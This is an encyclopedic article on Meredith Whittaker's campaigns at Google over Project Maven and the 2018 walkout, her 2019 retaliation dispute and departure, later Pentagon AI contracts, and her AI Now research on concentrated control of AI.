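# Meredith Whittaker's 2019 departure from Google, and the work before and after it

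## The campaigns against Project Maven and over sexual misconduct, 2018

Meredith Whittaker is an AI researcher and, since 2022, president of the Signal Foundation, the non-profit behind the encrypted messaging app Signal. She previously worked at Google for 13 years. In 2018 she helped lead two employee protests there, one against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage and one over the company's handling of sexual misconduct. In April 2019 she accused Google of punishing her for organizing, which Google denied, and she left that July.

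Whittaker started at Google in an entry-level job in 2006. She later founded its Open Research group and, according to Silicon Republic, held a programme role in Google Cloud, which sells computing services to businesses and governments. She also led product and engineering teams and co-founded M-Lab, a platform that measures network performance worldwide, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's biography *Meredith Whittaker*. In 2017 she co-founded the AI Now Institute at New York University. When the Maven dispute began, she was therefore a manager in the division whose chief had to defend the contract, and she could already criticize the industry from her post at AI Now.

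### Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording more video than human analysts could watch. The software's first task was to detect vehicles and other objects in the footage, in as many as 38 categories, according to *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, the Gizmodo article by Conger and Cameron that made Google's part public on 6 March 2018. The software also let the military track individuals as they came and went from different places. The Pentagon wanted it running within six months and had reportedly used it against the Islamic State since December 2017. Google provided access to TensorFlow, its open-source machine-learning software, and helped the Pentagon use it to recognize objects.

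Google had joined Project Maven as a subcontractor in 2017, but most of its staff did not know about it until the following year. *Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019), a Fortune article that draws on interviews with 32 current and former employees, reports that several senior engineers were already taking their concerns to management when an employee wrote an unsanctioned post about the project on Google's internal social network. That employee was probably Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer. The New York Times Magazine, in a passage reproduced by the AI Now Institute, credits her with calling attention to Maven in an internal blog post.

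Employees then took the argument to the company's weekly all-hands meeting. In March a woman who had left the Defense Department to avoid contributing to military technology asked executives how she could let them know that this was not okay. Google co-founder Sergey Brin told her that being able to ask the question was a powerful voice in itself. Management held three town halls on the ethics of AI. According to Kowitt, organizers made sure somebody raised Maven every week, kept a tally of colleagues who quit over it and handed out stickers. A few employees went on "interview strikes", refusing to help recruit staff.

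They also wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, in a letter the Guardian reprinted as *We work for Google* (2018). The signatories demanded that Google cancel the project immediately, and that it draft, publicize and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, had assured staff that the technology would not "operate or fly drones" or launch weapons. The signatories replied that this ruled out only a narrow set of direct uses, and that once the military had the software, it could easily use it in other ways. They also warned that the contract would damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent.

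*Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, The New York Times, 4 April 2018) reported that more than 3,100 employees had signed, including dozens of senior engineers. The Software Ethics Casebook puts the April total at nearly 4,000, and Kowitt puts the eventual total at nearly 5,000.

Google defended the contract. According to eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018), a spokesman told reporters that Google was working on one part of Maven, "specifically scoped to be for non-offensive purposes", using only unclassified data and open-source software available to any Google Cloud customer. The software flagged images for a person to review, and the company said the work was meant to save lives. Google also complained that most signatories had signed before it had a chance to explain the project, according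 to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*, an extract of the Times report.

Much of that defence concerned what the software did at the time, while the signatories worried about what the Pentagon would do with it later. Human review also does not rule out lethal use, since a commander can order a strike after an analyst has checked an image. Academics who backed the staff made both points in an open letter, *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*, which the International Committee for Robot Arms Control hosted and which had 1,179 signatures by late June. They tied Maven to "signature strikes", attacks on people whom the military selects by patterns of behaviour in surveillance footage rather than by known activities. They also predicted that commanders who came to trust the software would be tempted to reduce human review. Kate Crawford, Whittaker's co-founder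 at AI Now, signed the letter.

In May, Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees were resigning in protest. Laura Nolan, an engineer in Ireland whose work would have enabled later stages of Maven, also quit over it, and told Kowitt that the contract felt like "such a betrayal". Executives at DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, said they were completely opposed to military and surveillance work, according to a New York Times report quoted in The Loop's *Google, the Pentagon, and weaponized AI* (2018).

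In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published its AI Principles, which included a promise not to build AI for weapons. Most of the activists considered this a win, though neither of their demands was met as written. Google let the contract run out in March 2019 instead of cancelling it, and the principles still allowed other military work, such as cybersecurity. Pichai played down the pressure. "We don't run the company by referendum," he told a conference later that year, explaining that he had listened to the people who actually build AI. Some of those people had presumably signed the letter, so his account differs less from the activists' than it seems to.

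Whittaker's part in the Maven campaign is less well documented than her part in the walkout. Kowitt writes that she "was involved in the employee resistance" to Maven and to Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China that Google was developing in secret. *There's a Battle Brewing at Google Over Employee Speech*, a 2019 article from the American Civil Liberties Union, says that she challenged the company's work with the US military. She told The New York Times Magazine that the discovery of the contract "was a watershed moment", and that Google would have crossed a significant line if it had met no dissent. These accounts present her as a prominent opponent of the contract, but they do not credit her with raising the alarm or establish who drafted the letter.

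One objection to the Maven campaign is that it moved the work to other companies without stopping it. Clarifai, a smaller AI company, was also working on Maven. Maldonado (2019), in *At Amazon, Google, and More, Big Tech Employees Are Speaking Out*, reports that Liz O'Sullivan resigned from Clarifai in January 2019 after its chief executive said that it would probably provide technology for autonomous weapons. After Google left the project, the data-analysis company Palantir took over. The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* says that Google's contract was worth a few million dollars and puts Palantir's Maven business, eight years later, at $13 billion.

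The objection is right about Maven. The signatories had partly anticipated it, writing that Microsoft's and Amazon's participation did not make the work any less risky for Google, and their second demand was for a lasting rule at their own company. They had some success with that narrower aim for a while. In October 2018 Google declined to bid for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud contract, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its AI Principles. Google also said it lacked the necessary security clearances, as Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers* reports.

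### What became of the AI Principles

The rule lasted less than seven years. In December 2022 Google won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In February 2025 it deleted from the principles its promises to avoid weapons and to avoid surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, co-wrote the post explaining the change, which cited global competition for leadership in AI. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change.

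By March 2026 Google was supplying AI agents to the Pentagon's workforce of three million for unclassified tasks such as summarizing meetings, and was negotiating over classified work. On 27 April more than 580 employees, over 20 of them directors or vice presidents, asked Pichai to refuse the classified work. Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai* (2026) put the number above 600. Their argument differed from the one in 2018. A classified network is not connected to Google's own systems, so the company cannot see what its models are doing there, and the signatories concluded that the only safe course was to reject all classified work.

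Google signed within days. The Defense Department, now calling itself the War Department, named Google as one of eight companies in its *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. The contract permits "any lawful government purpose". It also states that the technology should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Beatrice Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon (*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026). Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, read the terms as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that got in the government's way. Google told its staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military.

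Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, resigned after spending two months trying to prevent the deal. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he describes lobbying Google's chief scientist over lunch and then messaging the chief executive directly. The headline of Collins (2026), *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, quotes a Google director who left in June. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had signed the April letter, resigned in October. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that she had stopped working the day after Google announced the deal, and that she also objected to the company's contract with Israel.

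A BBC report of 21 October, summarized in Chinese in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), also covered the researcher Andreas Kirsch, who had resigned that month because he thought Google's oversight of military uses was inadequate. Google told the BBC that it reviews all public-sector contracts by a consistent process under its AI Principles and bars any form of retaliation against staff who raise concerns.

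In November, the protesters won a concession that did not affect the contract. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, reports that an executive told British staff that Google would not enforce a lifetime ban on disparagement against former staff who criticize the company.

### The walkout

The second campaign of 2018 began in late October with a New York Times report that Google had paid Andy Rubin, the former head of its Android business, $90 million when he left, although it had found a sexual misconduct accusation against him credible. Rubin said the story contained "numerous inaccuracies". Employees who brought harassment complaints, meanwhile, were subject to forced arbitration, a contract term that sends workers' legal claims to a private arbitrator instead of a court.

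According to the Los Angeles Times (2019), Claire Stapleton, who worked at YouTube, started the walkout by emailing an internal list where women discussed their experiences at Google and suggesting that they do something. She and a circle of collaborators then opened a shared document for concerns and demands. Two days before the protest, Dobush (2018) reported in *Google Workers Are Planning a Walkout this Week* that just over 200 people planned to take part. On 1 November, at 11:10 a.m. in each time zone, people in 50 cities left their desks. The organizers put the number at about 20,000 (Fortune, 2018), which would be about one in five of the company's employees.

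Seven core organizers set out their case in New York Magazine that day, CNN (2018) reported, and Whittaker was one of six who later criticized Google's response on the podcast *Recode Decode*, according to Packt Hub. Kowitt calls her and Stapleton "instrumental in planning the walkout". The ACLU says the two led it, but the ACLU was a partner of Whittaker's institute, so Kowitt's wording is safer.

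The organizers published five demands, the last in two parts. In May 2019, Kowitt counted arbitration as the only demand Google had met, and the results below follow her account.

| Demand | Result by May 2019 |
|---|---|
| End forced arbitration in harassment and discrimination cases | Met |
| Commit to ending inequity in pay and opportunity, and release data on pay by gender, race and ethnicity | Not met |
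| Publish a report on sexual harassment, with the number and types of claims and the value of exit packages | Not met |
| Create one clear process for reporting misconduct safely and anonymously, open to contractors as well | Met in part: Google revamped its internal reporting channels |
| Have the chief diversity officer answer directly to the chief executive and advise the board | Not met |
| Appoint an employee representative to the board | Refused |

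Within days of the protest, Google stopped requiring arbitration for sexual harassment claims, but the organizers had asked it to do the same for discrimination claims. In February 2019, under further pressure, it ended forced arbitration for all employment disputes, which was more than they had asked for. Some of the employees then went to Washington to lobby Congress for a law against the practice.

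Executives responded far more warmly to the walkout than to the Maven letter. Pichai sent staff a memo of support beforehand and said on the day that he felt the anger too, and Ruth Porat, the chief financial officer, walked out with her team. Some organizers distrusted this support. They thought management was turning a protest into an approved company event, and asked why Porat did not use her position to carry out the demands. Fong-Jones resigned not long afterwards. Her biggest disappointment was that Google refused to give workers a board seat.

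### Where the leverage came from

The employees who opposed Maven had leverage because they could withhold their work. Google was competing for engineers, and some of the objectors would have had to build the project's later stages. A few million dollars was little to weigh against resignations, interview strikes and a bad reputation among recruits. Google could also leave quietly by letting the contract lapse.

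The walkout lasted only part of a day and disrupted little work, but it embarrassed Google because a fifth of the workforce was protesting a payment that executives could hardly defend in public. That may be why the executives joined in. The walkout also left them free to choose which demands to grant, and they chose one that didn't reduce their control over the company. Google refused to give workers a board seat, which would have given them a standing voice in decisions like the Maven contract.

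Both campaigns relied on the press because management had kept each matter secret and staff had found that internal forums changed nothing. Google maintained that the activists were a small, vocal group who did not speak for employees in general. That view is hard to reconcile with the turnout for the November walkout, but it fits the Maven campaign better, since perhaps one employee in twenty signed.

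A DeepMind researcher who spoke to Beatrice Nolan estimated that the letter against classified work had about a thousand signatures by early May 2026. Google's parent company employed nearly 191,000 people by July, according to Quartz (2026), so about one in two hundred had signed. The comparison with the earlier letter is a little unfair, since the later one had been circulating for a shorter time and the researcher said that many staff had never heard of it or of the deal. But the sums at stake had also grown, and rivals had accepted similar terms. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic, the one AI company to refuse them, a "supply chain risk" and ordered contractors to stop using its products.

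Laura Nolan, the engineer who quit over Maven, gave Fortune two further reasons for the change. The first is that cost-cutting and layoffs across the technology industry have weakened workers' leverage and made it harder for them to organize. The second is that Google learned from 2018. It closed many of its internal mailing lists and shut down the internal social network where most employees had first been able to read about Maven.

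## The retaliation dispute and the resignation, 2019

Whittaker said that her manager in Google Cloud told her in late December 2018, within two months of the walkout, that she would probably have to leave the division. In April 2019 she accused the company of retaliation, meaning punishment for raising complaints or organizing with colleagues. Neither the company nor any outside body appears to have published a finding on her claim.

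### From the December warning to the cancelled transfer

Whittaker gave the fullest account of those months in a statement to a staff meeting on 26 April 2019, which Packt Hub summarized from WIRED's reporting. The manager who had warned her in December met her again in March and told her that Cloud was seeking more revenue, and that AI Now and her work on AI ethics were "no longer a fit". The manager also said that Google had two kinds of people, those who quit and those who stay, hate every minute of it and "try to destroy it". Whittaker said this took her aback because she had always tried to make the company live up to its professed values.

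On 1 April, Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, approved Whittaker's transfer to the Research and Machine Intelligence group. She said Google cancelled the move about two weeks later.

In between, Google workers protested over the company's AI council, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Google had announced the council on 26 March as a group of eight outsiders who would advise the company on matters such as facial recognition and fairness. Kowitt (2019), in *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council*, traces its creation partly to the backlash over Maven. One of the eight was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. James had opposed the Equality Act, a bill to prohibit discrimination based on sex, sexual orientation and gender identity, and had written that it would open women's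 bathrooms and sports teams to "biological males".

A group calling itself Googlers Against Transphobia published a petition for James's removal. Its members argued that by appointing her, Google had put "proximity to power" ahead of the welfare of immigrants and of trans and other LGBTQ people. Liz Fong-Jones, who had already left Google but signed the petition, told Kowitt that employees had been asking the company to include marginalized people and its own staff in its discussions of AI, and that the company had done the opposite. Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, had justified the council by saying its members would "provide diverse perspectives". Such a council could reasonably include a conservative, but the petitioners objected that James's views denied equal treatment to people whom AI systems might harm.

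More than 900 employees had signed by midday on 1 April, according to CNN's *Google employees demand removal of conservative member from AI-ethics council* (2019). One organizer, an engineer, spoke to CNN anonymously for fear of retaliation. The total was about 2,500 when Gizmodo reported the end of the council, and eventually reached nearly 2,600, including Whittaker. Another of the council's eight members, Alessandro Acquisti of Carnegie Mellon University, had already turned down his seat on 30 March. Google ended the council on 4 April, after nine days. In a statement quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Google pulls plug on AI, tech advisory board*, the company said the council could not "function as we wanted" in the current environment and that it was "going back to the drawing board".

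Dean approved the transfer on the day the protest became public, so Packt Hub, following WIRED, must be wrong to place his approval a few days before staff drafted the petition. Kowitt's article, published on the afternoon of 1 April, reports that the petition had gone up that morning, and CNN gives the same date. Dean may or may not have known about the protest when he approved the transfer. The cancellation came after the protest, in mid-April.

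### The letter, the town hall and the labor board charge

On 22 April Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, the YouTube marketing manager who had started the walkout, sent colleagues a letter accusing Google of retaliating against several organizers. *Employees Accuse Google of Retaliating Against Them for Their Organizing Efforts* (Kowitt, 2019) reports that ten other employees signed it. Whittaker wrote that just after Google announced the end of the council, she learned that her role would change dramatically and that, to stay at the company, she would have to give up both her work on AI ethics and the AI Now Institute.

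Stapleton wrote that two months after the walkout she faced a demotion and the loss of half the people who reported to her. After she complained to human resources and her vice president, she wrote, her manager began to ignore her, and someone told her to go on medical leave although she was not ill. Google reversed the demotion, "at least on paper", after she hired a lawyer. Executives then told staff by email that she had never been demoted, which she disputed. When she left in June, Google said its own investigation had found no evidence of retaliation. The investigation concerned her job at YouTube, so it has no direct bearing on Whittaker's dispute with Cloud.

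The two organizers also claimed that their experience was typical. They wrote that they had collected 350 stories during the walkout, and that people who reported discrimination, abuse or unethical conduct tended to suffer for it while the perpetrators often went unpunished. A Google product manager later described these on Twitter as 350 accounts of retaliation. The letter, which Boing Boing reprinted, does not support that description, because the organizers had gathered the stories for a protest about sexual misconduct and working conditions, and they asked anyone whose story involved retaliation to submit it again. The stories also cannot establish how common retaliation was at Google, because the contributors had chosen to come forward.

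Google denied the allegation the same day. A spokesperson told Kowitt that "there has been no retaliation here" and that the company prohibits workplace retaliation and investigates all allegations. The spokesperson said employees and teams are "regularly and commonly given new assignments, or reorganized" in order "to keep pace with evolving business needs".

The two sides were partly describing the same events but disagreed about the motive. Whittaker and Stapleton had written that retaliation is often hard to recognize and can consist of "icy conversations, gaslighting, project cancellations, transition rejections, or demotions". Any large company also cancels projects and turns down transfers for reasons other than punishment. Google's statement that reorganizations are common therefore could not establish the motive for this one.

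More than 350 people attended the town hall on 26 April, by Packt Hub's count, and other Google offices could watch it live. *Google Employees Call for ‘May 1 Day of Action’* (Kowitt, 2019) cites an internal post that put the full audience at roughly 10,000, including people who streamed the video later. The organizers demanded an open investigation of human resources, a public response from the co-founder Larry Page, and action on the walkout's demands, one of which they said Google had partly met. They also called for a day of protest on 1 May, when staff could take a personal sick day, join a May Day rally or refuse to interview job candidates, a tactic some of them had used against Maven. Google declined to comment on the plan but pointed to a statement that it had several channels for reporting concerns, some of them anonymous, and investigated every allegation of retaliation.

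Some who publicly supported the organizers had complaints of their own. Fong-Jones wrote that Google had made her leave early after she gave notice, although no policy required it, and that human resources and her managers blamed each other. Alex Hanna, a social scientist in Google Cloud, called the two organizers' cases "the tip of the iceberg". The organizers also published anonymous accounts from other staff. In one, an employee said they had reported a team leader for sexual harassment and their manager had called it overreacting.

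In the week of the letter, an unidentified individual also accused Google of breaking a New Deal-era ban on punishing employees for collective action over working conditions, Eidelson and Bergen (2019) reported in *Google Accused of Retaliating Against Staff in New Labor Case*. The case was with the New York office of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces private-sector workers' right to organize. It was unclear whether the individual was Whittaker, Stapleton or somebody else. Google repeated its denial but declined to comment further on the filing.

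The charge ended without a ruling. The matching docket, the NLRB's *Google, LLC* (2019), gives 22 April as the filing date and lists a letter of 13 December 2019 approving a request to withdraw. People withdraw such charges because they have settled, expect the agency to dismiss the case, or no longer want to pursue it. Since the reason here is unknown, the withdrawal is not evidence for or against Google.

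### Organizing or revenue

Whittaker's trouble began before the council protest. Her manager first warned her three months before Google announced the council, and the March meeting also came before the petition. She mentioned neither conversation in her letter, which started with the end of the council, so colleagues who read only the letter could easily have thought the petition was the cause.

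At the town hall, Whittaker pointed to an earlier cause. She said Google had supported her work at AI Now for years, and what had changed "is that I began to organize". She said she had been rated "exceeds expectations" three years running, all tied to AI Now and her contributions to AI ethics, but after she helped organize the walkout, "things suddenly changed". These remarks come from *Google Accused of Retaliating Against Employees Who Criticize Company* in The Western Journal, a conservative outlet, which took them from The Daily Caller, but they are consistent with the rest of her account.

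The dates fit her explanation. The warning came less than two months after the walkout, and Stapleton, who worked in a different part of the company, reported trouble at about the same time. If the three years of ratings included 2018, they suggest that opposing Maven had not by itself hurt Whittaker. Still, Maven was a Cloud contract, so managers in that division had more reason than most to resent her.

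But in November 2018 Google had also named Thomas Kurian, formerly of Oracle, to succeed Diane Greene as head of the division, Google Cloud. Sundar Pichai praised Kurian's "product vision, customer focus, and deep expertise" in a statement quoted by Vanian (2018). A division preparing for a chief with those priorities might well have looked for people whose work brought in no sales. Whittaker, who spent much of her time on a university institute that criticized the AI industry, would have been easy to find. The warning came about six weeks after the announcement, so the timing supports this explanation about as well as it supports hers.

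Packt Hub calls the manager's request strange because Cloud had its own team working on ethical concerns about AI, but a company can want ethics staff to review its products without wanting a business unit to pay for outside research. If Whittaker accurately reported the manager's remark about people who stay and try to destroy the company, the manager had dissent in mind as well as revenue. Only her side of the conversation is public, though, and Google did not answer specific questions about the town hall.

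The cancelled transfer is better evidence of retaliation than either conversation. If the problem was that Whittaker earned nothing for Cloud, moving her to a research group to do the same work would have solved it, and the head of research had agreed to take her. But Google cancelled the move and, by her account, told her to give up AI Now if she wanted to stay. Between the approval and the cancellation, she joined a protest that forced Google to abandon a council it had just announced.

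The cancellation may also have an innocent explanation. The research group may have lost the budget for the post, or someone senior may have objected to employing a person who also ran an outside institute critical of the industry. That objection would have come late, since Google had rewarded her for that work for three years. Google does not appear to have offered either explanation publicly. Its statement that employees regularly receive new assignments doesn't answer this part of her complaint, because she had found a new assignment and Google took it away.

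On this evidence, Whittaker's claim is stronger for April than for December. The walkout, the search for revenue, or both could have led Cloud to push her out. Retaliation is the more likely explanation for the cancelled transfer, but that judgement depends on her account of Dean's approval and of what her managers told her. Messages between Cloud and the research group from the first half of April would probably settle the matter, but they are not public.

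### The farewell note

Whittaker shared a farewell note with colleagues, then published it on 16 July and moved to full-time work at AI Now. Google's spokeswoman said only that she had resigned and that the company would continue working with policymakers, academics and others on the issues. In the note, Whittaker discusses what employees can do about a company of Google's size and whether they can do it from inside. Little of her argument depends on who was right about the transfer.

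She began by arguing that Google's data and computing resources were helping it expand, and that in the ordinary pursuit of quarterly earnings it was gaining "significant and largely unchecked power to impact our world". ThePrint's *Google protest leader leaves, warns of company’s unchecked power*, a Bloomberg report, quotes the passage. Her examples were faster extraction of fossil fuels and the spread of surveillance technology, and she called the question of who benefits and who bears the risk one of the most urgent of the time. Her own career partly contradicts "largely unchecked", because in just over a year employees had helped to end a Pentagon contract, a censored search project for China and the external AI council. But each time they had to act after management had decided, and they had no formal right to be consulted about the next decision.

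This is also why she doubted that a company could police itself through in-house ethics work. Such work lasts as long as managers fund it, and hers had lost its place in Cloud when, according to her manager, the division wanted more revenue. The external council was hardly more independent, since Google chose its members and could dissolve it by issuing a statement. Google answered that it was being transparent about how it applied its AI Principles. Those principles did restrain Google for a time, but it had written them and could change them, as it did in 2025 when it deleted the promise on weapons.

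Whittaker had also come to see her own seat "at the table" as being for show. An employee known for criticizing AI can make a company look open to criticism without changing what it sells. Her judgement seems too harsh on her earlier years at Google, when she founded a research group and co-founded M-Lab with the company's support, but it fits 2019 better. Google had rated her work on AI ethics highly, but that did not protect the work when it conflicted with her managers' plans.

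She proposed organizing as the remedy, because workers know what they are building, can refuse to build it, and are harder to ignore as a group than as individual advisers. She had told Fortune earlier in the year that people in the industry were beginning to say, "I don't want to be complicit in this". In a later interview with Silicon Republic, she doubted that anyone could win such a fight "once and for all", and said the aim was for workers, and others at risk from a company's practices, to build enough power to push back each time.

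Technology workers are a small, well-paid and unelected group, and their view of a military contract or an advisory council may differ from the public's. Whittaker partly answered this objection in the same interview by also calling for regulation and public oversight, since companies' interests "are not always a public interest". Organizers also depend for their jobs on the company they are organizing against, and if Whittaker was right about retaliation, her case shows how an employer can push out an organizer without firing them.

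By mid-July, four of the seven core organizers of the walkout had left Google: Whittaker, Stapleton, Celie O'Neil-Hart and Erica Anderson. Fong-Jones posted the tally on Twitter. Packt Hub counts five by including Fong-Jones, a prominent organizer but not one of the seven. The movement had lost most of its best-known leaders within nine months of the walkout, though this does not establish that Google drove them out. Bloomberg suggested that investors might welcome Whittaker's departure, because protests had hindered government cloud contracts, which companies might pursue more aggressively if the protests faded. Irene Knapp, a senior software engineer who stayed, said that the remaining activists had been teaching their organizing skills to new people, and that Whittaker would not have left without knowing this.

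## Research at the AI Now Institute on who controls AI

When Whittaker moved to the AI Now Institute full time in July 2019, the institute was less than two years old and had taken money from Google. Her work there started with bias in AI systems and led her to argue more broadly that, because a few companies own the data and computing power modern AI needs, they have too much say over products, research and policy.

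### Founding and funding

Whittaker (2019), in *Written Testimony of Meredith Whittaker*, dates AI Now to 2016, while the institute's website gives 2017. The first AI Now report came out in September 2016, and New York University launched the institute on 15 November 2017. *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*, from the university's engineering school, NYU Tandon, introduced Whittaker as both a new faculty member and the head of Google's Open Research Group. Kate Crawford, the other founder, also worked in industry, as a principal researcher at Microsoft. Whittaker held both posts until she left Google, three months after she said the company had told her to give up AI Now.

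Microsoft, Google and DeepMind partly funded the institute, according to a December 2019 Intercept article about universities that took industry money to study AI ethics. InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that profiles advocacy groups, lists Microsoft Research and DeepMind among past funders but not Google itself. The difference matters little because DeepMind and Google had the same parent company. Foundations also funded the institute, including the Ford Foundation, which approved $250,000 in August 2019 for two years of policy research on AI and civil rights.

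The AI Now Institute had an obvious conflict of interest when it studied the AI industry with the industry's money. It criticized Google and Microsoft by name while they were supporting it, so they evidently did not control its conclusions, but funders can also influence which questions researchers study. The institute says it has never let funders dictate its research. Since mid-2022, it has operated as an independent organization and refused corporate money.

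### *Discriminating Systems*

In April 2019, the month Whittaker accused Google of retaliation, AI Now published *Discriminating Systems* (West, Whittaker and Crawford, 2019), a study of gender and race in the AI workforce. It drew on a year-long review of research from computer science, the social sciences and the humanities, and collected statistics that others had compiled. Women made up 18% of authors at 21 leading AI conferences, fewer than 20% of AI professors and, according to the companies' websites, 15% of AI research staff at Facebook and 10% at Google. Black workers made up 2.5% of Google's full-time workforce and 4% of Facebook's and Microsoft's.

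The figures for Black workers cover whole companies, including sales and office staff, so they do not show how many Black people worked on AI. The study's closest figure for the AI field is a count by Timnit Gebru, a computer-vision researcher and co-founder of the group Black in AI, who was one of six Black people among 8,500 at the field's main conference in 2016. West and colleagues acknowledged that companies tightly control their hiring data, and that nobody had published figures on transgender workers. They also distrusted a World Economic Forum estimate that 22% of AI workers were women, because it relied on LinkedIn profiles and guessed gender from first names.

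The study's main claim is that a discriminatory workforce and discriminatory software are "two versions of the same problem". One of its examples is an experimental tool that Amazon built to rank job applicants. The tool learned from the company's past hiring and began to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". Amazon's engineers tried to correct this, could not be sure they had succeeded, and abandoned the tool.

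This is good evidence that a company's past discrimination can pass into its software through the data, but weaker evidence that a more diverse team would have built something better. Any team that trained a model on the same CVs might have got the same result. A more diverse team might have noticed the problem sooner, but this example doesn't show whether it would have.

Several of the recommendations repeated demands from the Google walkout. West and colleagues asked companies to publish pay by race and gender, report the number and types of harassment claims, and include contractors in their goals for equal pay. They also wanted assessments of whether some systems "should be designed at all". Whittaker took the question of who should make that decision to Congress.

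### Testimony to the House science committee

Whittaker testified on 26 June 2019, three weeks before she published her farewell note to Google. Much of her testimony was about systems used on people who had no say in them. In Arkansas, software that set the hours of home care for chronically ill people contained an error that left many of them without enough care. Some could not get food or turn themselves to prevent bedsores. The error was discovered because a legal aid organization sued and eventually audited the system.

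Another case was a risk assessment tool that US immigration authorities had used since 2013 to help decide whether to detain a migrant or release them on bond. Officials modified it several times to restrain overly punitive agents. In 2017 they changed it so that it could only recommend detention. The authorities held more than 43,000 immigrants without criminal records that year, over three times as many as the year before. Whittaker called the impact of the change "profound" and cited a Reuters report for the numbers, but that report is about the Trump administration's general policy of detaining migrants, which would have raised the numbers anyway. The case is better evidence for her larger point that officials can turn a tool to a new purpose however accurate it is.

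Whittaker doubted that companies' ethics codes would help, because none had public enforcement or clear penalties. She cited Google's AI Principles, which promised not to build technology that violated human rights. Google kept developing Dragonfly, the censored search engine, and never explained how the project was consistent with that promise.

Whittaker asked Congress for four laws:

- Companies and public bodies would have to assess an AI system's likely effects, with public comment, before they bought or used it. Canada had already adopted AI Now's framework for such assessments in government.
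- Technology companies would have to waive trade secrecy and other legal claims that obstruct oversight.
- Anyone using AI in decisions about consumers would have to name the system and its vendor.
- Whistleblowers and conscientious objectors in technology companies would get stronger protection.

The first three would have given outsiders information, and the first would also have let them object before a purchase. None would have changed who owned the data and computers, although the same testimony describes that ownership as a main source of the companies' power.

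### The argument from data and computing power

Whittaker told the committee that neural networks, the technique behind most current systems, had existed for decades, and that only the quantity of data and computing power available to run them was new. In *The Steep Cost of Capture*, Whittaker (2021) put this more strongly, writing that the decade's advances "were not due to fundamental scientific breakthroughs".

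The essay traces the pattern from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program, according to Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research*, but the history is a little more mixed. *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (2024) recounts how a small team of graduate students built AlexNet on graphics chips and beat models trained on tens of thousands of ordinary processors. The team concluded that it could improve its results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets", and the industry then spent heavily on both. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was an advance in technique, but it does little to weaken Whittaker's claim about where power lies, because Google researchers published it.

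Few companies have both resources. The largest collect data through products that people already use, and spread the cost of data centres over many customers. Whittaker told the committee that start-ups mostly rent their computing power from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and get data by scraping the web, buying from brokers or making deals with hospitals and schools. The cloud companies therefore earn money from start-ups that compete with them. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* adds that developers must pay for more computing power both to train bigger models and to answer users' queries.

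OpenAI and Anthropic, which Whittaker did not name in 2019, are a partial exception. They now compete with Google for the strongest public model, so new companies can evidently catch up. But both relied on cloud companies for computing power and billions of dollars in investment, as one would expect from her account of start-ups.

Control of these resources also gives companies influence over research. A university that wants to study the largest models needs access to a company's machines or models. In *The Steep Cost of Capture*, Whittaker compares this with the Cold War, when the US military shaped academic research and punished dissenters. According to Biometric Update, her examples of company influence include doctorates sponsored by industry, company offices on campuses, and a partnership between Amazon and the National Science Foundation to define "fairness".

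The comparison is inexact in one respect, because technology companies compete with one another and a researcher who falls out with Google can still apply to Microsoft. But the companies' interests often coincide on regulation. Funding from outside the industry can support critics but not much model-building. Gebru, whom Google had fired after she criticized its work on language models, started an independent institute in 2021 with $3.7 million from foundations. That is enough to pay researchers to examine other people's models, but far too little to train a leading one.

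Whittaker saw the same influence in policy. In the early 2020s the US government was planning a National AI Research Resource, which would give academics and students shared computing power and data. She told FedScoop that unless the plan fundamentally changed, it would be "a large subsidy going directly to Big Tech", because the government would license much of the infrastructure from those companies. The AI Now Institute made the same objection in a formal comment with the research group Data & Society.

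Google and IBM supported the project, telling FedScoop that using several cloud providers would open AI research to more people and also benefit small companies. Both sides could be right, since more academics would get to use large computers, and the companies would get public money and a firmer place in the country's research. The two sides mainly disagreed about whether the government should have built its own computers, which would have taken longer and might have cost more.

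### Whether open models spread power

Companies that call an AI model "open" usually release its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that others can download and run it. In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed*, a paper in Nature, Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) examined the benefits of openness across models, data, labour, software frameworks and computing power. They found that outsiders can inspect, reuse and build on open systems. But they concluded that openness alone does not disturb the concentration of power, and that companies often use talk of openness in ways that make it worse.

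The case for open weights has become stronger since then. By late 2026 the best downloadable models were only months behind the best closed ones. A hospital or university that can manage with a slightly older model can run one on machines it chooses and adapt it to its own work. The developer can't take the model back, raise its price or watch how it is used. Academics can study it without asking permission, which addresses part of Whittaker's complaint about research. Free models that are only a few months behind also limit what the closed companies can charge.

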